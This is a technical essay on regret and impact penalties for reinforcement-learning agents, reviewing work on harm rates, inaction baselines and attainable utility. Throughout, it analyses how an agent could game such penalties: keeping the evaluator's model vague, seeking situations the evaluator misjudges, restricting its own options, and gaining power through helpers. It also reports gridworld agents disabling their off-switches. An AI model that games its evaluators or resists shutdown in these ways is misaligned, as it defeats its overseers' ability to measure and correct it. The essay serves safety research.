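Often nobody observes what an alternative would have produced, so the evaluator has to infer it from a causal model. If the model is too uncertain, the evaluator may not be able to rate any alternative clearly above the agent's choice. If the model is wrong, the evaluator may penalize good choices or overlook bad ones. An agent can exploit either weakness if it can influence the model or choose the situations in which the evaluator uses it.

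### A model that can't tell the boxes apart

Suppose one box holds 10 and the other 6, as before, but the evaluator never sees inside either. After the agent chooses, the evaluator uses a causal model to predict which box held 10. The prediction is correct with probability *p*, which is at least one half. The evaluator knows *p*, so it gives the box predicted to hold 10 an expected value of 10p + 6(1 − p) = 6 + 4p and the other box 10 − 4p.

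If the agent opened the named box, its measured regret is 0. If it opened the other one, its measured regret is the difference between the two values, 8p − 4. The agent chose blindly, so each case happens half the time:

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\times 0 + \tfrac{1}{2}(8p-4) = 4p-2$$

The true hindsight regret averages 2 regardless of the model, but the measured regret averages 2 with a perfect model, 1 when *p* is 0.75, and 0 when the model is no better than a coin toss. This is another case of late evidence raising the comparator, but here the agent doesn't have to hide a box. It gains whenever the model supports weaker conclusions from the same records.

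The agent's score is 8 − λ(4p − 2), so lowering *p* by 0.1 raises the score by 0.4λ. With λ at 5, the agent would give up as much as 2 units of reward to lower *p* from 0.9 to 0.8. If the model learns from the agent's own experience, the agent could lower *p* by skipping experiments that would improve the model.

The incentive arises because the evaluator above calculates the expected value of each box before taking the larger. The expected hindsight maximum instead takes the larger value in each possible case and then averages, so it stays at 10, and measured regret averages 2 at every *p*. But to calculate it, the evaluator must know how the contents of the two boxes are related.

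Overconfidence also removes the incentive, but not in a useful way. If the evaluator treats the model's prediction as certain, it counts a regret of 4 whenever the agent opened the box the model didn't predict, and the average is again 2 at every *p*. When *p* is one half, it penalizes the agent at random. So the agent benefits from a vague model only if the evaluator takes the vagueness into account, as a well-calibrated evaluator should.

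As with other evidence, the agent has no reason to keep the model vague if it can consult the model before choosing.

### Regret in a robot's physics model

The robotics proposal by Yang and colleagues uses the vulnerable order. It defines the regret of an attempt as

$$\max_{\mathbf a}\; \mathbb{E}_{\xi}\big[J(\xi,\mathbf a) - J(\xi,\mathbf a^F)\big]$$

Here $\mathbf a^F$ is the plan the robot carried out, $\mathbf a$ is any other plan, and $J$ is the return. The expectation averages over ξ, the physical situations that are plausible under the model, given the observed attempt. The formula computes the expected advantage of each plan, then takes the maximum.

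Suppose a robot drops a part, and success would have been worth 1. There are ten equally plausible causes, each with its own remedy. If the model can identify the cause, one plan would certainly have worked, and the regret is 1. If it can't, the best plan would have worked in one case out of ten, and the regret is 0.1. In the paper, zero regret means that no action could have avoided the failure. But regret can also be close to zero because the model can't identify which action would have avoided it.

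This consequence follows from applying the box calculation to Yang and colleagues' formula, but they do not report it. Their system uses the hindsight comparison to update its estimate of the physics, plan the next attempt and train the robot's policy. It does not subtract regret from the reward. If a designer did subtract it, the robot would have an incentive to keep its physics model vague.

The proposed system discourages vagueness when the robot plans ahead. It runs several models and subtracts a term for how much their predictions disagree, so the robot tends to avoid plans whose results it can't predict. The regret formula has no such term, and adding one would make the problem worse. In the example with ten causes, deducting just 0.1 from each alternative for disagreement would reduce the regret to zero.

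### When the data allow a range of answers

Some vagueness remains however much data the evaluator has. *What's the Harm?* (Kallus, 2022) gives the example of a test of two versions of a website, in which half the users shown each version click. Changing the version may have affected nobody, or it may have led half the users to click who otherwise wouldn't have and stopped the other half from clicking.

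The same thing can happen in medicine. Suppose an old and a new treatment each cure half of all patients, and the agent gives everyone the new one. Let *h* be the share of patients for whom the new treatment fails and the old one would have worked. If both treatments cure the same people, *h* is 0. If each cures exactly those whom the other doesn't, *h* is 0.5. An evaluator that counts a regret of 1 for each such patient therefore can't tell whether the average regret is 0, 0.5 or anything in between. For general cure rates, the range is

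$$\max(m_{\text{old}}-m_{\text{new}},\,0) \;\le\; h \;\le\; \min(m_{\text{old}},\,1-m_{\text{new}})$$

Kallus applies these bounds within each group of patients who share the same recorded features and then averages across groups. He proves that the resulting range is the narrowest the data can support. It shrinks to a single number only if, in each group where the two policies give different treatments, at least one of those treatments always leads to the same outcome.

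The evaluator still has to charge some number, and each choice rewards different behaviour. Suppose the results of a test come in after everyone has received the new treatment. At hospital A, the test shows that half the patients could be cured only by the old treatment and half only by the new one. At hospital B, it shows that half the patients have a 90% chance of a cure with either treatment and the rest have a 10% chance with either. The evaluator's average regret per patient is then:

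| What the evaluator charges | Without the test | With hospital A's test | With hospital B's test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower bound | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Midpoint | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| Upper bound | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.1 |

A penalty based on the lower bound rewards the agent for keeping records coarse. At hospital A, its penalty is 0.5λ lower per patient if nobody runs the test. If the penalty uses the upper bound instead, the agent has an incentive to run tests that help nobody. Running the test at hospital B lowers its penalty by 0.4λ per patient, although the two treatments are equally good for every group the test identifies. Using the midpoint halves both incentives, so the agent still gains 0.25λ per patient by avoiding the test at hospital A and 0.2λ by running it at hospital B.

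The agent may not need much control over the records. *Estimation of Treatment Harm Rate via Partitioning* (2025) shows that dividing patients into two groups is enough to reach either the best lower bound or the best upper bound on the harm rate. A single yes-or-no entry in each patient's file could therefore move the penalty as far as a complete set of features could.

An advantage of the lower bound is that it equals ex-ante regret given the recorded features, so an agent that gives each group the treatment with the higher cure rate receives no penalty. As with the covered labels, the designer would also have to penalize a decision not to record a feature that could have guided the treatment.

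As in Sarver's model, the penalty can't change which treatment the agent prefers for a given patient if every shortfall has the same weight, but it can if the weights are unequal. *Policy Learning with Asymmetric Counterfactual Utilities* (2022) considers the principle "do no harm", under which killing a patient who would have survived untreated is worse than withholding treatment from a patient it would have saved.

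Suppose 60% of patients recover with a drug and 50% without it. Each option's score is its recovery rate minus weighted regret, and the designer gives regret a weight of 3 when the drug did harm and 1 when the agent withheld a drug that would have worked. If *h* is the share of patients whom the drug would harm, the share whom it would save is *h* + 0.1. Treating scores 0.6 − 3*h* and withholding scores 0.5 − (*h* + 0.1) = 0.4 − *h*, so treating is better only if *h* is below 0.1. The recovery rates are consistent with any *h* from 0 to 0.4. The paper proposes minimizing the largest possible loss relative to the alternatives. Treating could score up to 0.6 less than withholding, while withholding could score at most 0.2 less than treating, so an agent following this rule would withhold the drug.

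*Counterfactual Harm* (2025) is more sceptical of such comparisons. It points out that even a perfectly executed randomized experiment gives only a range, and that studies with narrower ranges rely on extra assumptions about how a patient's possible outcomes are related. Ranking treatments by harm can also form a cycle, as it would with options A, B and C in the earlier example. The paper describes an alternative measure that, like ex-ante regret, can be calculated from any data that determine the treatments' average effects.

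A designer could instead set a limit on harm. For outcomes that are either good or bad, *Conformal Policy Learning with Distribution-Free Safety Guarantees* (2026) presents a method that keeps the probability of leaving someone worse off than without treatment below a preset level α. But the paper notes that a policy could trivially stay within the limit by treating each person with probability α. Withholding treatment never counts as harm under this definition, so it is an exempt default, like buying nothing in the jam shop.

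### Training a model to give definite answers

Yang and colleagues use the structure and training of their model to try to determine how the outcomes of different actions are related. In one part of the training, the model takes the outcome of one action, infers the physical situation, and predicts what another action would have done. It then infers the situation again from that prediction and has to recover the original outcome.

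The three accounts of the boxes from the start of the discussion show a limit of this test. If the model assumes the boxes always match, a 10 on the left implies a 10 on the right, which implies a 10 on the left. If it assumes they always differ, the round trip goes from 10 to 6 and back to 10. Both accounts pass the test. If the model assumes the contents are independent, its guess about the right box contains no information about the left one, so it fails to recover the original outcome half the time. The test therefore penalizes the independent account even if that account is true, and it can't distinguish between the other two.

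The test is designed to keep information about the action out of the model's picture of the situation. It also discourages vague answers, but a definite answer can still be wrong. For example, if the boxes are really independent, the average hindsight regret is 1, but the two accounts that pass the test would give 0 or 2.

### Setting the correlation in advance

*Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* has the designer state the assumption openly. Its method subtracts a penalty from each outcome, equal to a weight β times the harm rate, which is the probability that the chosen action does worse than a reference action. To compute that probability, the method assumes that the possible outcomes of the two actions follow bell curves with a correlation ρ that the designer sets:

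$$\text{harm rate} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{r'-r}{\sqrt{s^2+s'^2-2\rho s s'}}\right)$$

Here $r$ and $s$ are the mean and standard deviation of the chosen action's outcome, and $r'$ and $s'$ are those of the reference action. Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution below x.

Suppose the chosen action is better by 1 on average and both standard deviations are 1. The harm rate is 31% if ρ is −1, 24% if ρ is 0, 16% if ρ is 0.5, and 0 if ρ is 1. All four values of ρ fit the same records, so the data can't identify ρ. The paper acknowledges this and recommends repeating the analysis with a range of plausible values.

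The formula also gives an agent that does worse than the reference a reason to want noisy records, because more unexplained variation pushes the harm rate toward one half. If ρ is 0 and both standard deviations rise from 1 to 7, the harm rate falls from 76% to 54% for an action that is worse than the reference by 1, and rises from 24% to 46% for an action that is better by 1.

In simulations with 1,000 individuals and 20 time steps, where the researchers could calculate both possible outcomes, the method had the lowest average harm of the four policies they compared. Its average outcome was the second highest, after the policy that ignored harm. The researchers then applied it to records of 8,916 synthetic HIV patients over 60 months:

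| Policy | Estimated outcome | Estimated harm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Historical treatment | 3.345 | 0.383 |
| Learned, ignoring harm | 6.063 | 0.268 |
| Learned with harm penalty, ρ = 0, β = 3 | 5.324 | 0.122 |
| Learned with harm penalty, ρ = 0, β = 7 | 5.095 | 0.065 |
| Learned with harm penalty, ρ = 1, β = 3 | 5.701 | 0.130 |
| Learned with harm penalty, ρ = 1, β = 7 | 5.066 | 0.077 |

Across all nine combinations of ρ and β that the researchers tried, the penalty reduced estimated harm by between 51% and 76% and the estimated outcome by between 6% and 19%. But the HIV records contain only the outcomes of the treatments that patients received, so the researchers had to estimate harm with the same formula they had used to train the policy. These results show that the policy did well on its training measure, and only the simulations test it against actual harm.

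The policy that ignores harm has an estimated harm rate of 0.268 at every value of ρ, although the formula would normally give a different rate for each. This suggests that the researchers scored all the policies with a single value of ρ. If so, the table shows how ρ affects training, but not how much the harm estimates depend on ρ.

The paper also proves a bound on how far the learned policy can fall short of the best one. One term in the bound is proportional to the largest error in the estimated harm rate, divided by (1 − γ)². When γ is 0.9, that division multiplies the error by 100. More data can reduce the part of the error that comes from estimating averages and standard deviations, but not the part that comes from a wrong ρ.

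### Errors in learned values

An evaluator can also be wrong about ordinary expected values. As with reward shaping, these errors cancel if the evaluator computes regret from actual outcomes, but not if it looks up a learned value for the agent's action.

Let $\hat V$ and $\hat Q$ be the learned versions of the optimal values, so that the measured regret of a step is $\hat V(s_t) - \hat Q(s_t,a_t)$. The one-step overestimate is the amount by which the value of an action exceeds what the evaluator's own values imply about the reward and the next state:

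$$e(s,a) = \hat Q(s,a) - \mathbb{E}\big[r + \gamma \hat V(s')\big]$$

Using this to replace $\hat Q$ in the measured regret gives

$$\hat V(s_t) - \mathbb{E}\big[r_t + \gamma \hat V(s_{t+1})\big] - e(s_t,a_t)$$

When the discounted steps are added up, the intermediate values cancel as before, provided the evaluator gives the end of the task a value of zero. The penalized objective is therefore

$$(1+\lambda)V^\pi(s_0) - \lambda \hat V(s_0) + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t e(s_t,a_t)\Big]$$

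The middle term is the same for every policy. The last term is a bonus equal to λ times the discounted sum of the overestimates along the agent's path, and it draws the agent toward states where the evaluator's values are inconsistent in this direction.

Suppose the evaluator rates the narrow door at 12, although it leads to an outcome worth 5, and values everything else correctly. The narrow door then has a measured regret of 0 and scores 5. The wide door leads to an outcome worth 8, which is 4 less than the narrow door's rating, so it has a measured regret of 4 and scores 8 − 4λ. The agent chooses the narrow door, the worse of the two, when λ exceeds 0.75.

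In that example, the error spares the agent a penalty but never gives it a bonus. Errors can't produce a bonus if the evaluator sets $\hat V$ to the highest $\hat Q$ in each state, because measured regret then can't be negative. If separate networks estimate $\hat V$ and $\hat Q$, the estimates may disagree. Suppose the agent can leave a room and collect 8, or wait there for nothing. The evaluator assigns a value of 8 to the room, 8 to leaving and 8.5 to waiting, so each step of waiting has a regret of −0.5. With γ at 0.9, the bonuses for waiting forever add up to 5λ, so the agent never leaves once λ exceeds 1.6. Setting the room's value to 8.5 removes the bonuses and raises the threshold to 16, but leaving then has a regret of 0.5 because waiting is still overvalued.

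Many errors have no effect on the comparison. Yang and colleagues divide the error in a predicted return into a part common to all plans and a part specific to each plan. If a model overestimates the robot's battery equally under every plan, the error cancels when the evaluator subtracts one return from another. The ranking of two plans stays correct as long as the true difference between their returns is larger than the difference between their specific errors. Only errors that favour a regret-penalized agent's own actions over the alternatives help the agent.

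Continued learning can remove some of these errors. Methods such as fitted Q-iteration, which *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* uses to train its policy, move the estimated value of each recorded action toward the reward plus the discounted value of the next state. This reduces one-step overestimates for those actions. An agent that keeps returning to an overrated action would therefore generate the data that corrects the overestimate. But the agent can also influence an evaluator that learns from its behaviour.

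### Does low regret require an accurate model?

An agent with a vague model should choose badly, which would raise its regret. Richens and Everitt (2024) prove a version of this in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*. They consider an agent that must make good decisions after many different changes to its environment, without retraining. If its regret is low after all of them, its policy must contain an approximate causal model of the environment, which becomes exact as regret goes to zero. The proof mixes changes in different proportions and finds where the agent's decision switches.

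An outsider could work out what an agent believes about a box from its switching point, the sure amount at which it stops opening the box and takes the sure amount instead. Suppose the box holds 10 with probability 0.9 and otherwise 6, so its expected value is 9.6. An agent with a vague model gives each possibility an even chance and values the box at 8. Offered a sure 5, it correctly opens the box. Offered a sure 9, it wrongly takes the 9 and has an ex-ante regret of 0.6. By varying the sure amount, the outsider could find that the agent switches at 8. An agent with low regret at every amount would have to switch near 9.6.

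Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove a similar result for agents that pursue many goals in one environment. Their procedure gives the agent a choice between two incompatible goals and infers from its action which goal is more likely to succeed. Suppose the agent can handle sequences of up to *n* sub-goals, and its chance of success is never more than a fraction δ below the best possible. The error in the recovered probability of any transition *P* is then at most

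$$\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

For a transition with a probability of one half and a δ of 0.1, the maximum error is 0.24 if *n* is 11 and 0.07 if *n* is 101. The researchers tested the procedure in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. Their agents failed completely at some goals, which broke the theorem's assumption, but the average error was still low and fell as the agents learned to handle longer sequences. The theorem doesn't extend to agents that care only about the next step. Richens and colleagues prove that such an agent can be optimal without its policy revealing anything about the transition probabilities.

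In both results, the agent knows which change or goal it faces. In *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?*, Yamin, Deka and colleagues (2026) study agents that must work out for themselves which environment they are in. They prove that a nearly optimal agent must distinguish in its memory between two environments that require different actions at the same point. They test this in a corridor with a fork at the end, where the controls for up and down are sometimes swapped. Choosing an arm at random succeeds half the time. An agent without memory succeeded in 19% of trials, because it often failed to commit to either arm, while agents that had to work out the controls from memory succeeded in 75% to 88%. After these agents had tried one arm and returned to the fork, a simple classifier could detect from their internal state whether the controls were swapped, with at least 97% accuracy.

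These theorems are about true regret, which somebody outside the agent would have to measure. If an agent does well only by the standards of its own model, the procedure of Richens and colleagues recovers that model, whether or not it is accurate. In the two-box room, an agent that gives each box an even chance of holding 10 has no regret by its own model, whichever box it opens. A penalty computed from that model only requires the agent to act consistently with its beliefs.

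The tasks must also vary enough to expose a vague belief. The agent that values the single box at 8 has no regret if the alternative is always a sure 5. An agent that can choose its tasks could stick to those where its vague beliefs cause no regret. Yamin and colleagues' theorem likewise requires memory to separate environments only where the difference affects what the agent should do.

Even a model that passes every such test can leave hindsight regret undetermined. Richens and Everitt's theorem lets us recover what would happen under each intervention, but not how the outcomes of different actions are related in a particular case. For example, the three accounts of the boxes lead to the same choices when the alternative is any guaranteed amount, but they imply different average hindsight regret.

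An agent could also act on accurate knowledge while a separate component computes its regret from a vague model. Richens and colleagues stress that their theorem proves that the policy encodes a model, not that the agent uses it for anything such as planning. A designer might prevent this mismatch by extracting the model from the policy and using it to compute the penalty. The agent could then keep the comparison vague only by acting as if it knew less, which would reduce its reward. However, Richens and colleagues' theorem covers only environments that the agent can fully observe, which excludes closed boxes. Richens and Everitt's theorem covers only decisions that don't affect the environment.

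### Freezing the evaluator

The most direct way to stop an agent from making the model vaguer is to train the model separately and then freeze it. *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* comes close to this. It estimates the harm rate from existing records, adjusts all the recorded outcomes once, and only then trains the policy, so the policy can't change the estimate. But because the policy learns from those fixed records, the experiments don't show what happens when an agent gathers its own experience under a frozen evaluator.

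Such an agent can't make the model vaguer, but it can choose situations where the model is already vague. Suppose the evaluator identifies the better box with probability 0.9 in a familiar room, and with probability 0.6 in an unfamiliar room whose boxes hold 9 and 5. The familiar room scores 8 − 1.6λ and the unfamiliar one 7 − 0.4λ. Once λ exceeds about 0.83, the agent prefers the unfamiliar room, although its boxes are worse.

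The agent also still provides the evidence that the frozen model interprets. Even if the designer fixed the model's parameters in the robot example, an ambiguous attempt would still leave ten plausible causes. And because a frozen evaluator doesn't learn, the agent continues to benefit from an overrated action however often it takes it.

The training data limit the evaluator too. Yang and colleagues note that a robot that always responds to a situation the same way provides no evidence about other responses. The guarantees in *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* assume the recorded data vary enough to estimate the value of every action. A designer could collect data using randomly chosen actions, keep the evaluator fixed while the agent trains, and refit it between rounds on new data that the agent did not select. Random actions would improve the estimates of each action's average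 result, but they would not reveal how the results of different actions are related.

A simulator can provide that information for simulated tasks. Yang and colleagues plan to copy a simulated scene and run another action with the same random seed, so they can observe the alternative's outcome instead of inferring it. They would then compare their model's regret estimates with the regret in the simulator. If the evaluator is frozen, the designer would have to repeat this comparison in the situations that the agent comes to prefer during training, because a model that is accurate in most situations can still be vague in those.

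## Baselines in impact penalties

An impact penalty compares the world after the agent acts with a baseline, so the designer again has to ask whether the agent can influence the baseline. Researchers have studied this question longer for impact penalties than for regret penalties, and have tested several answers in small simulated worlds.

The motive is that reward functions leave things out. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, begin with a robot that has to cross a room quickly and finds a vase on the shortest path. The reward depends only on arriving, so the robot walks through the vase. A designer can't list everything the robot should leave alone, but can subtract a general charge for changing the world:

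$$r(s_t,a_t) - \lambda\, d(s_{t+1};\, b_{t+1})$$

Here $b$ is the baseline state and $d$ measures the deviation from it. The penalty weight λ should be high enough that the agent won't break a vase to save a second, but low enough that it will still break eggs when asked for an omelette.

### Three baselines

The **starting-state baseline** is the world as it was when the agent began. It works if the agent is the only source of change. Otherwise the penalty also covers changes the agent did not cause, so the agent has a reason to prevent them, which Krakovna and colleagues call interference. In their example, a dish of sushi travels along a conveyor belt toward a hungry customer. If the customer eats it, the starting state becomes unreachable, so the agent takes the dish off the belt.

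The **initial inaction baseline** is the state the world would be in now if the agent had done nothing since the start. If a conveyor belt carries sushi to a customer, the agent has no reason to interfere, because the customer would have eaten the sushi anyway. Now suppose the belt carries a vase that will fall off the end and break, and the agent earns a reward for taking it off. The vase breaks in the baseline, so the agent receives a penalty for every step at which it is still intact. If the penalty is λ per step and 15 steps remain, leaving the vase safe incurs 15λ. Putting it back on the belt might incur only 3λ before it breaks, and the agent has already collected its reward. The agent therefore has an incentive to undo what the designer wanted, which is called offsetting.

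The **stepwise inaction baseline** is the state that would have followed if the agent had done nothing instead of its last action. *Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) introduced it to prevent offsetting. The agent is penalized once for rescuing the vase, when it collects the reward. After that, the intact vase is part of the baseline, so putting it back would count as a new change.

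An agent can't influence either of the older baselines, which are its starting state and what would have happened without it. It lowers its penalty by moving the actual world toward the baseline. The stepwise baseline depends on the agent's earlier actions, because each comparison starts from the state those actions produced. This removes the reason to put the vase back, but it also means that the agent is no longer penalized for a change once it has made it.

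### Measuring the deviation

The simplest measure asks how hard it would be to get back to the baseline. Krakovna and colleagues define the reachability of state $y$ from state $x$ as

$$R(x;y) = \max_\pi\, \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma_r^{N_\pi(x;y)}\big]$$

where $N_\pi(x;y)$ is the number of steps that policy π needs to get from $x$ to $y$. If the discount factor $\gamma_r$ is 1, only the chance of ever getting there matters. If it is below 1, distant states count as less reachable. *Unreachability* is 1 minus the reachability of the baseline from the current state. It takes its maximum value of 1 after any irreversible act, so an agent that has broken one vase pays nothing more for breaking another hundred.

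*Relative reachability* looks at all states instead of only the baseline:

$$d_{RR}(s_t;b_t) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal S|}\sum_{s \in \mathcal S} \max\big(R(b_t;s) - R(s_t;s),\, 0\big)$$

This is the average loss of reachability across the set of states $\mathcal S$. Suppose a room holds some vases, and a state records only which of them are broken. Breaking one vase puts half of all states out of reach, because half of them include that vase intact. Breaking a second puts half of the remainder out of reach, for a total loss of 0.75. The measure increases with the damage, but in this example its value for a hundred broken vases is less than twice its value for one.

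*Attainable utility*, the measure that Turner and colleagues proposed, replaces states with a set of auxiliary reward functions, which stand for other goals the agent might have. In the notation of Krakovna and colleagues, it is

$$d_{AU}(s_t;b_t) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal R|}\sum_{i \in \mathcal R} \big|V_i(b_t) - V_i(s_t)\big|$$

where $V_i(s)$ is the most the agent could earn from state $s$ if it pursued goal $i$. If each goal is to reach one particular state, the values become reachabilities. The bars matter, because they make the agent pay for gains in ability as well as losses.

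The version of Turner and colleagues compares actions. If ∅ is the action of doing nothing and $Q_i$ gives the optimal values for goal $i$, the agent maximizes

$$r(s,a) - \lambda\,\frac{\sum_i |Q_i(s,a) - Q_i(s,\varnothing)|}{\sum_i Q_i(s,\varnothing)}$$

The denominator keeps the size of the penalty from depending on the units of the auxiliary rewards.

Turner and colleagues penalize gains in a robot's ability to achieve goals, as well as losses, to discourage it from avoiding shutdown. If doing nothing would lead to the robot being off, then avoiding shutdown raises its ability to achieve almost any goal, and a penalty on losses alone would not count this. However, penalizing gains also discourages the robot from becoming better at the right task, which seems unobjectionable. Krakovna and colleagues point out that penalizing gains can hinder desirable changes more than penalizing only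 losses does.

### Effects that arrive later

The stepwise baseline can miss delayed effects. If the agent puts a vase on a conveyor belt that will later break it, the vase is still intact one step later. By the time the vase breaks, it would have broken even if the agent had done nothing on that step, so the agent never receives a penalty for breaking it.

Turner and colleagues describe a robot that will be shut down unless it disables its off-switch within two steps. Its only auxiliary goal is to stay on, worth 1 per step. With γ at 0.996, disabling the switch at once is worth 250. Idling for one step is worth 249, because the robot could still disable the switch on the next step. The penalty is therefore based on a difference of 1, although the real effect of disabling the switch is 250. The formula compares the action with idling for one step and then pursuing the auxiliary goal as well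 as possible, which here means disabling the switch.

The remedy is an inaction rollout, which predicts what would happen if the agent stayed idle from some state onward. The evaluator makes one such prediction from the current state and another from the baseline, and compares them. The vase on the belt then breaks in only one of the two. Turner and colleagues compare the predictions at a single later time. Krakovna and colleagues average over all later times, with $s_{t+k}^{(t)}$ standing for the state after $k$ idle steps:

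$$RV_i(s_t) = (1-\gamma)\sum_{k=0}^{\infty}\gamma^k\, V_i\big(s_{t+k}^{(t)}\big)$$

Rollouts penalize the agent for starting a delayed effect, but they don't give it a reason to stop the effect afterwards. Suppose an agent has to go to the shop and opens the front door to leave. The stepwise baseline penalizes it once, for opening the door. After that, the door stays open by default, so the agent gains nothing by closing it, even if strangers could walk in.

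The omission can be serious. Suppose a car travels along a straight road at constant speed unless the agent brakes, and a pedestrian is crossing at a red light ahead. When the agent first accelerates, the car hits the pedestrian in the rollout, so the agent receives a penalty of, say, 10λ, whether or not it later stops. At the light, driving on is the default and adds no penalty. Braking changes the outcome by the same 10, so a measure that counts gains as well as losses adds another 10λ. The total penalty is then 20λ for stopping and 10λ for running the light. If only losses count, the total is 10λ either way, and saving a few seconds can be enough to make the agent run the light. Under the initial inaction baseline, the car never moves and the pedestrian is unharmed, so the agent is penalized for the collision but not for braking.

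Offsetting is therefore harmful for the vase on the belt and useful for the door and the car. The intact vase is the purpose of the task, while the open door is a by-product. A baseline doesn't capture this distinction, but the designer can build it into the task reward. If the agent earns 1 for every step at which the vase is intact, instead of a single reward for taking it off the belt, then letting the vase break loses 1 per step and avoids a penalty of λ, so the agent leaves the vase alone as long as λ is below 1. The designer can then use the initial inaction baseline and let the agent offset everything else.

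If the reward comes only at isolated moments, another option is to restart the inaction baseline each time the agent earns it, so that completed parts of the task become part of the default. This hybrid still needs rollouts at each restart and at the end. The initial inaction baseline also requires the evaluator to know how much time has passed since the start, so the penalty no longer depends only on the agent's previous and current states.

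### Doing nothing as the reference

Both inaction baselines assume that doing nothing is a harmless default. Krakovna and colleagues describe a car on a winding road, where a driver who stopped acting at any point would crash. The baseline outcome is therefore a crash, and the agent isn't penalized for spilling coffee on the seats because the crash would have spilled it anyway. They suggest a better default, such as following the road, but acknowledge that such a default is hard to define without knowing the task.

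The stepwise baseline also guarantees that an idle agent incurs no penalty, which makes idleness an exempt default, like buying nothing in the jam shop. In Turner and colleagues' experiments, agents earn 1 for reaching a goal, which ends the episode and brings every auxiliary value to zero. The numerator of the penalty then equals the denominator, so the agent's score is 1 − λ. When λ exceeds 1, finishing the task scores worse than idling, so the agent never finishes it.

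### Sushi, vase and box

Krakovna and colleagues tested every combination of three baselines and three measures in gridworlds, simple simulations in which an agent moves from square to square. These included the sushi and vase worlds described earlier and a box world, in which a box blocks the way to the goal. On the short route, the agent pushes the box into a corner, where it stays for good. On a slightly longer route, the agent pushes the box aside and can still move it back.

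The agents learned by trial and error over 10,000 episodes and did not observe the performance score that the researchers used to judge them. Without any penalty, the agent usually left the sushi alone and almost always left the rescued vase alone, but it pushed the box into the corner. With a penalty, the results were:

| World and measure | Starting state | Initial inaction | Stepwise inaction |
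|---|---|---|---|
| Sushi, unreachability | Leaves sushi | Leaves sushi | Leaves sushi |
| Sushi, relative reachability or attainable utility | Takes sushi off belt | Leaves sushi | Leaves sushi |
| Vase, most versions of the measures | Vase stays safe | Puts vase back | Vase stays safe |
| Vase, undiscounted reachability measures that count only losses | Vase stays safe | Vase stays safe | Vase stays safe |
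| Box, unreachability | Box in corner | Box in corner | Box in corner |
| Box, relative reachability or attainable utility | Box pushed aside | Box pushed aside | Box pushed aside |

The baseline causes the interference and the offsetting, but the unreachability measure causes the failure in the box world. Pushing the box in either direction is strictly irreversible, because moving it back leaves the agent on the other side of it. Unreachability is therefore 1 for both routes, so the agent takes the shorter one.

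Two of the successes are less impressive than they look. Unreachability avoids interference in the sushi world because the agent can never reach the starting state, so the penalty is always 1 and has no effect. The undiscounted measures avoid offsetting because taking a vase off a belt is reversible, so it incurs no penalty for the agent to offset. One discounted version of attainable utility that counts only losses also sometimes avoided offsetting under the initial inaction baseline, which Krakovna and colleagues attribute to learning not having converged.

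Turner and colleagues ran a similar comparison in five worlds, changing one design choice at a time. Their full method, with the stepwise baseline, rollouts and a penalty for gains as well as losses, passed all five. With the initial inaction baseline, the agent put the vase back on the belt. With the starting-state baseline, it interfered with a moving pallet and disabled its off-switch. It also disabled the switch when the penalty counted only losses. The auxiliary rewards were random, so the designer did not have to specify what counted as damage, and as few as five were enough to make the agent cautious.

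The two studies agree on nearly everything they both tested, except that the starting-state agents of Krakovna and colleagues left the off-switch alone. This agreement is stronger evidence for the explanations of each incentive than for the penalties as a practical method. Krakovna and colleagues gave their agents a perfect model of what doing nothing would lead to. They also chose the penalty weight that gave the best hidden performance score, which a designer could not do for a task whose side effects are unknown. A badly chosen weight therefore can't explain the failures, but the successes may be harder to reproduce. The version that Turner and colleagues trained without a model disabled the off-switch, for the reason illustrated by the numbers 249 and 250.

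### Restricting one's own future choices

Relative reachability and attainable utility both depend on the best the agent could do from a given state, which depends on the actions it will have available. An agent can therefore lower its penalty by making some of those actions unavailable to itself.

Suppose a robot earns a reward for walking eight squares east to a blue button. A red button lies three squares south of the middle of its path. The only auxiliary goal is to press the red button, worth 1 with a discount of 0.9 for each step it takes to get there. The robot starts seven steps away, comes within three, and is seven away again when it arrives. Under the stepwise baseline, it pays for the gain in ability on the way in and for the loss on the way out. Added up without further discounting, the deviations come to

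$$2\,(0.9^3 - 0.9^7) \approx 0.50$$

Now suppose the robot can first block itself, without using a turn, from moving south for the next 12 turns. The quickest way to the red button is then to wait above it until the block ends and walk three squares down, which takes 15 steps. Blocking itself lowers the attainable value from $0.9^7$ to $0.9^{15}$, a deviation of 0.27. The walk east then adds no penalty, because the robot can still get above the button before the block ends from anywhere along the path, so moving and staying put give the same attainable value. The robot would give up as much as 0.23λ of reward for the chance to block itself.

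The robot never intended to go south, so the block removes only an option it would not have used, just as Sarver's diner avoids a restaurant because of a dish she would not order. In this layout, the incentive disappears if the measure counts only losses, because the penalty would then be 0.25 for the unblocked walk and 0.27 for the block. Changing the baseline does not remove the incentive. Under either of the other two baselines, the robot is penalized whenever it could press the red button sooner than it could have from its starting square, so it would still gain by making itself slower.

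If the robot can block its own movement, the description of the state should include whether south is available. The penalty then becomes an ordinary reward that depends on the previous and current states, and an agent that maximizes an ordinary reward has no conflict with its later self. But the robot still moves to the state in which south is unavailable, because its penalties are lower there. The defect is easier to see in this form, because the reward now depends on a variable that the designer didn't mean to reward.

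The agent has an incentive to restrict itself because these measures define impact by the best it could do with its own actions. A penalty that compared the positions of objects, for example, would not change when the agent restricted itself. But someone would then have to choose which features matter, and avoiding that choice is the main advantage of these measures.

A penalty that depends only on what one agent can do may also fail to count what another agent does on its behalf. An agent with a capable helper may have no more power than before according to the formula, even though the two together have much more. This matters most for penalties meant to keep an agent from gaining power, since the agent can have that power indirectly. The stepwise baseline is especially vulnerable because each comparison starts from a world in which the helper already exists. A regret penalty has a similar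 gap, because an agent that handed its decisions to a helper would have few options left, and so little regret to penalize.

The same focus on one agent also limits whom the penalty protects. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026), which studies how a network could learn to care for someone and keep doing so, observes that attainable utility preservation and a related method preserve the agent's own options. It applies similar reasoning to harm suffered by the one receiving care, and makes avoiding that harm a constraint that takes priority over the agent's other goals.

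### How a regret penalty differs

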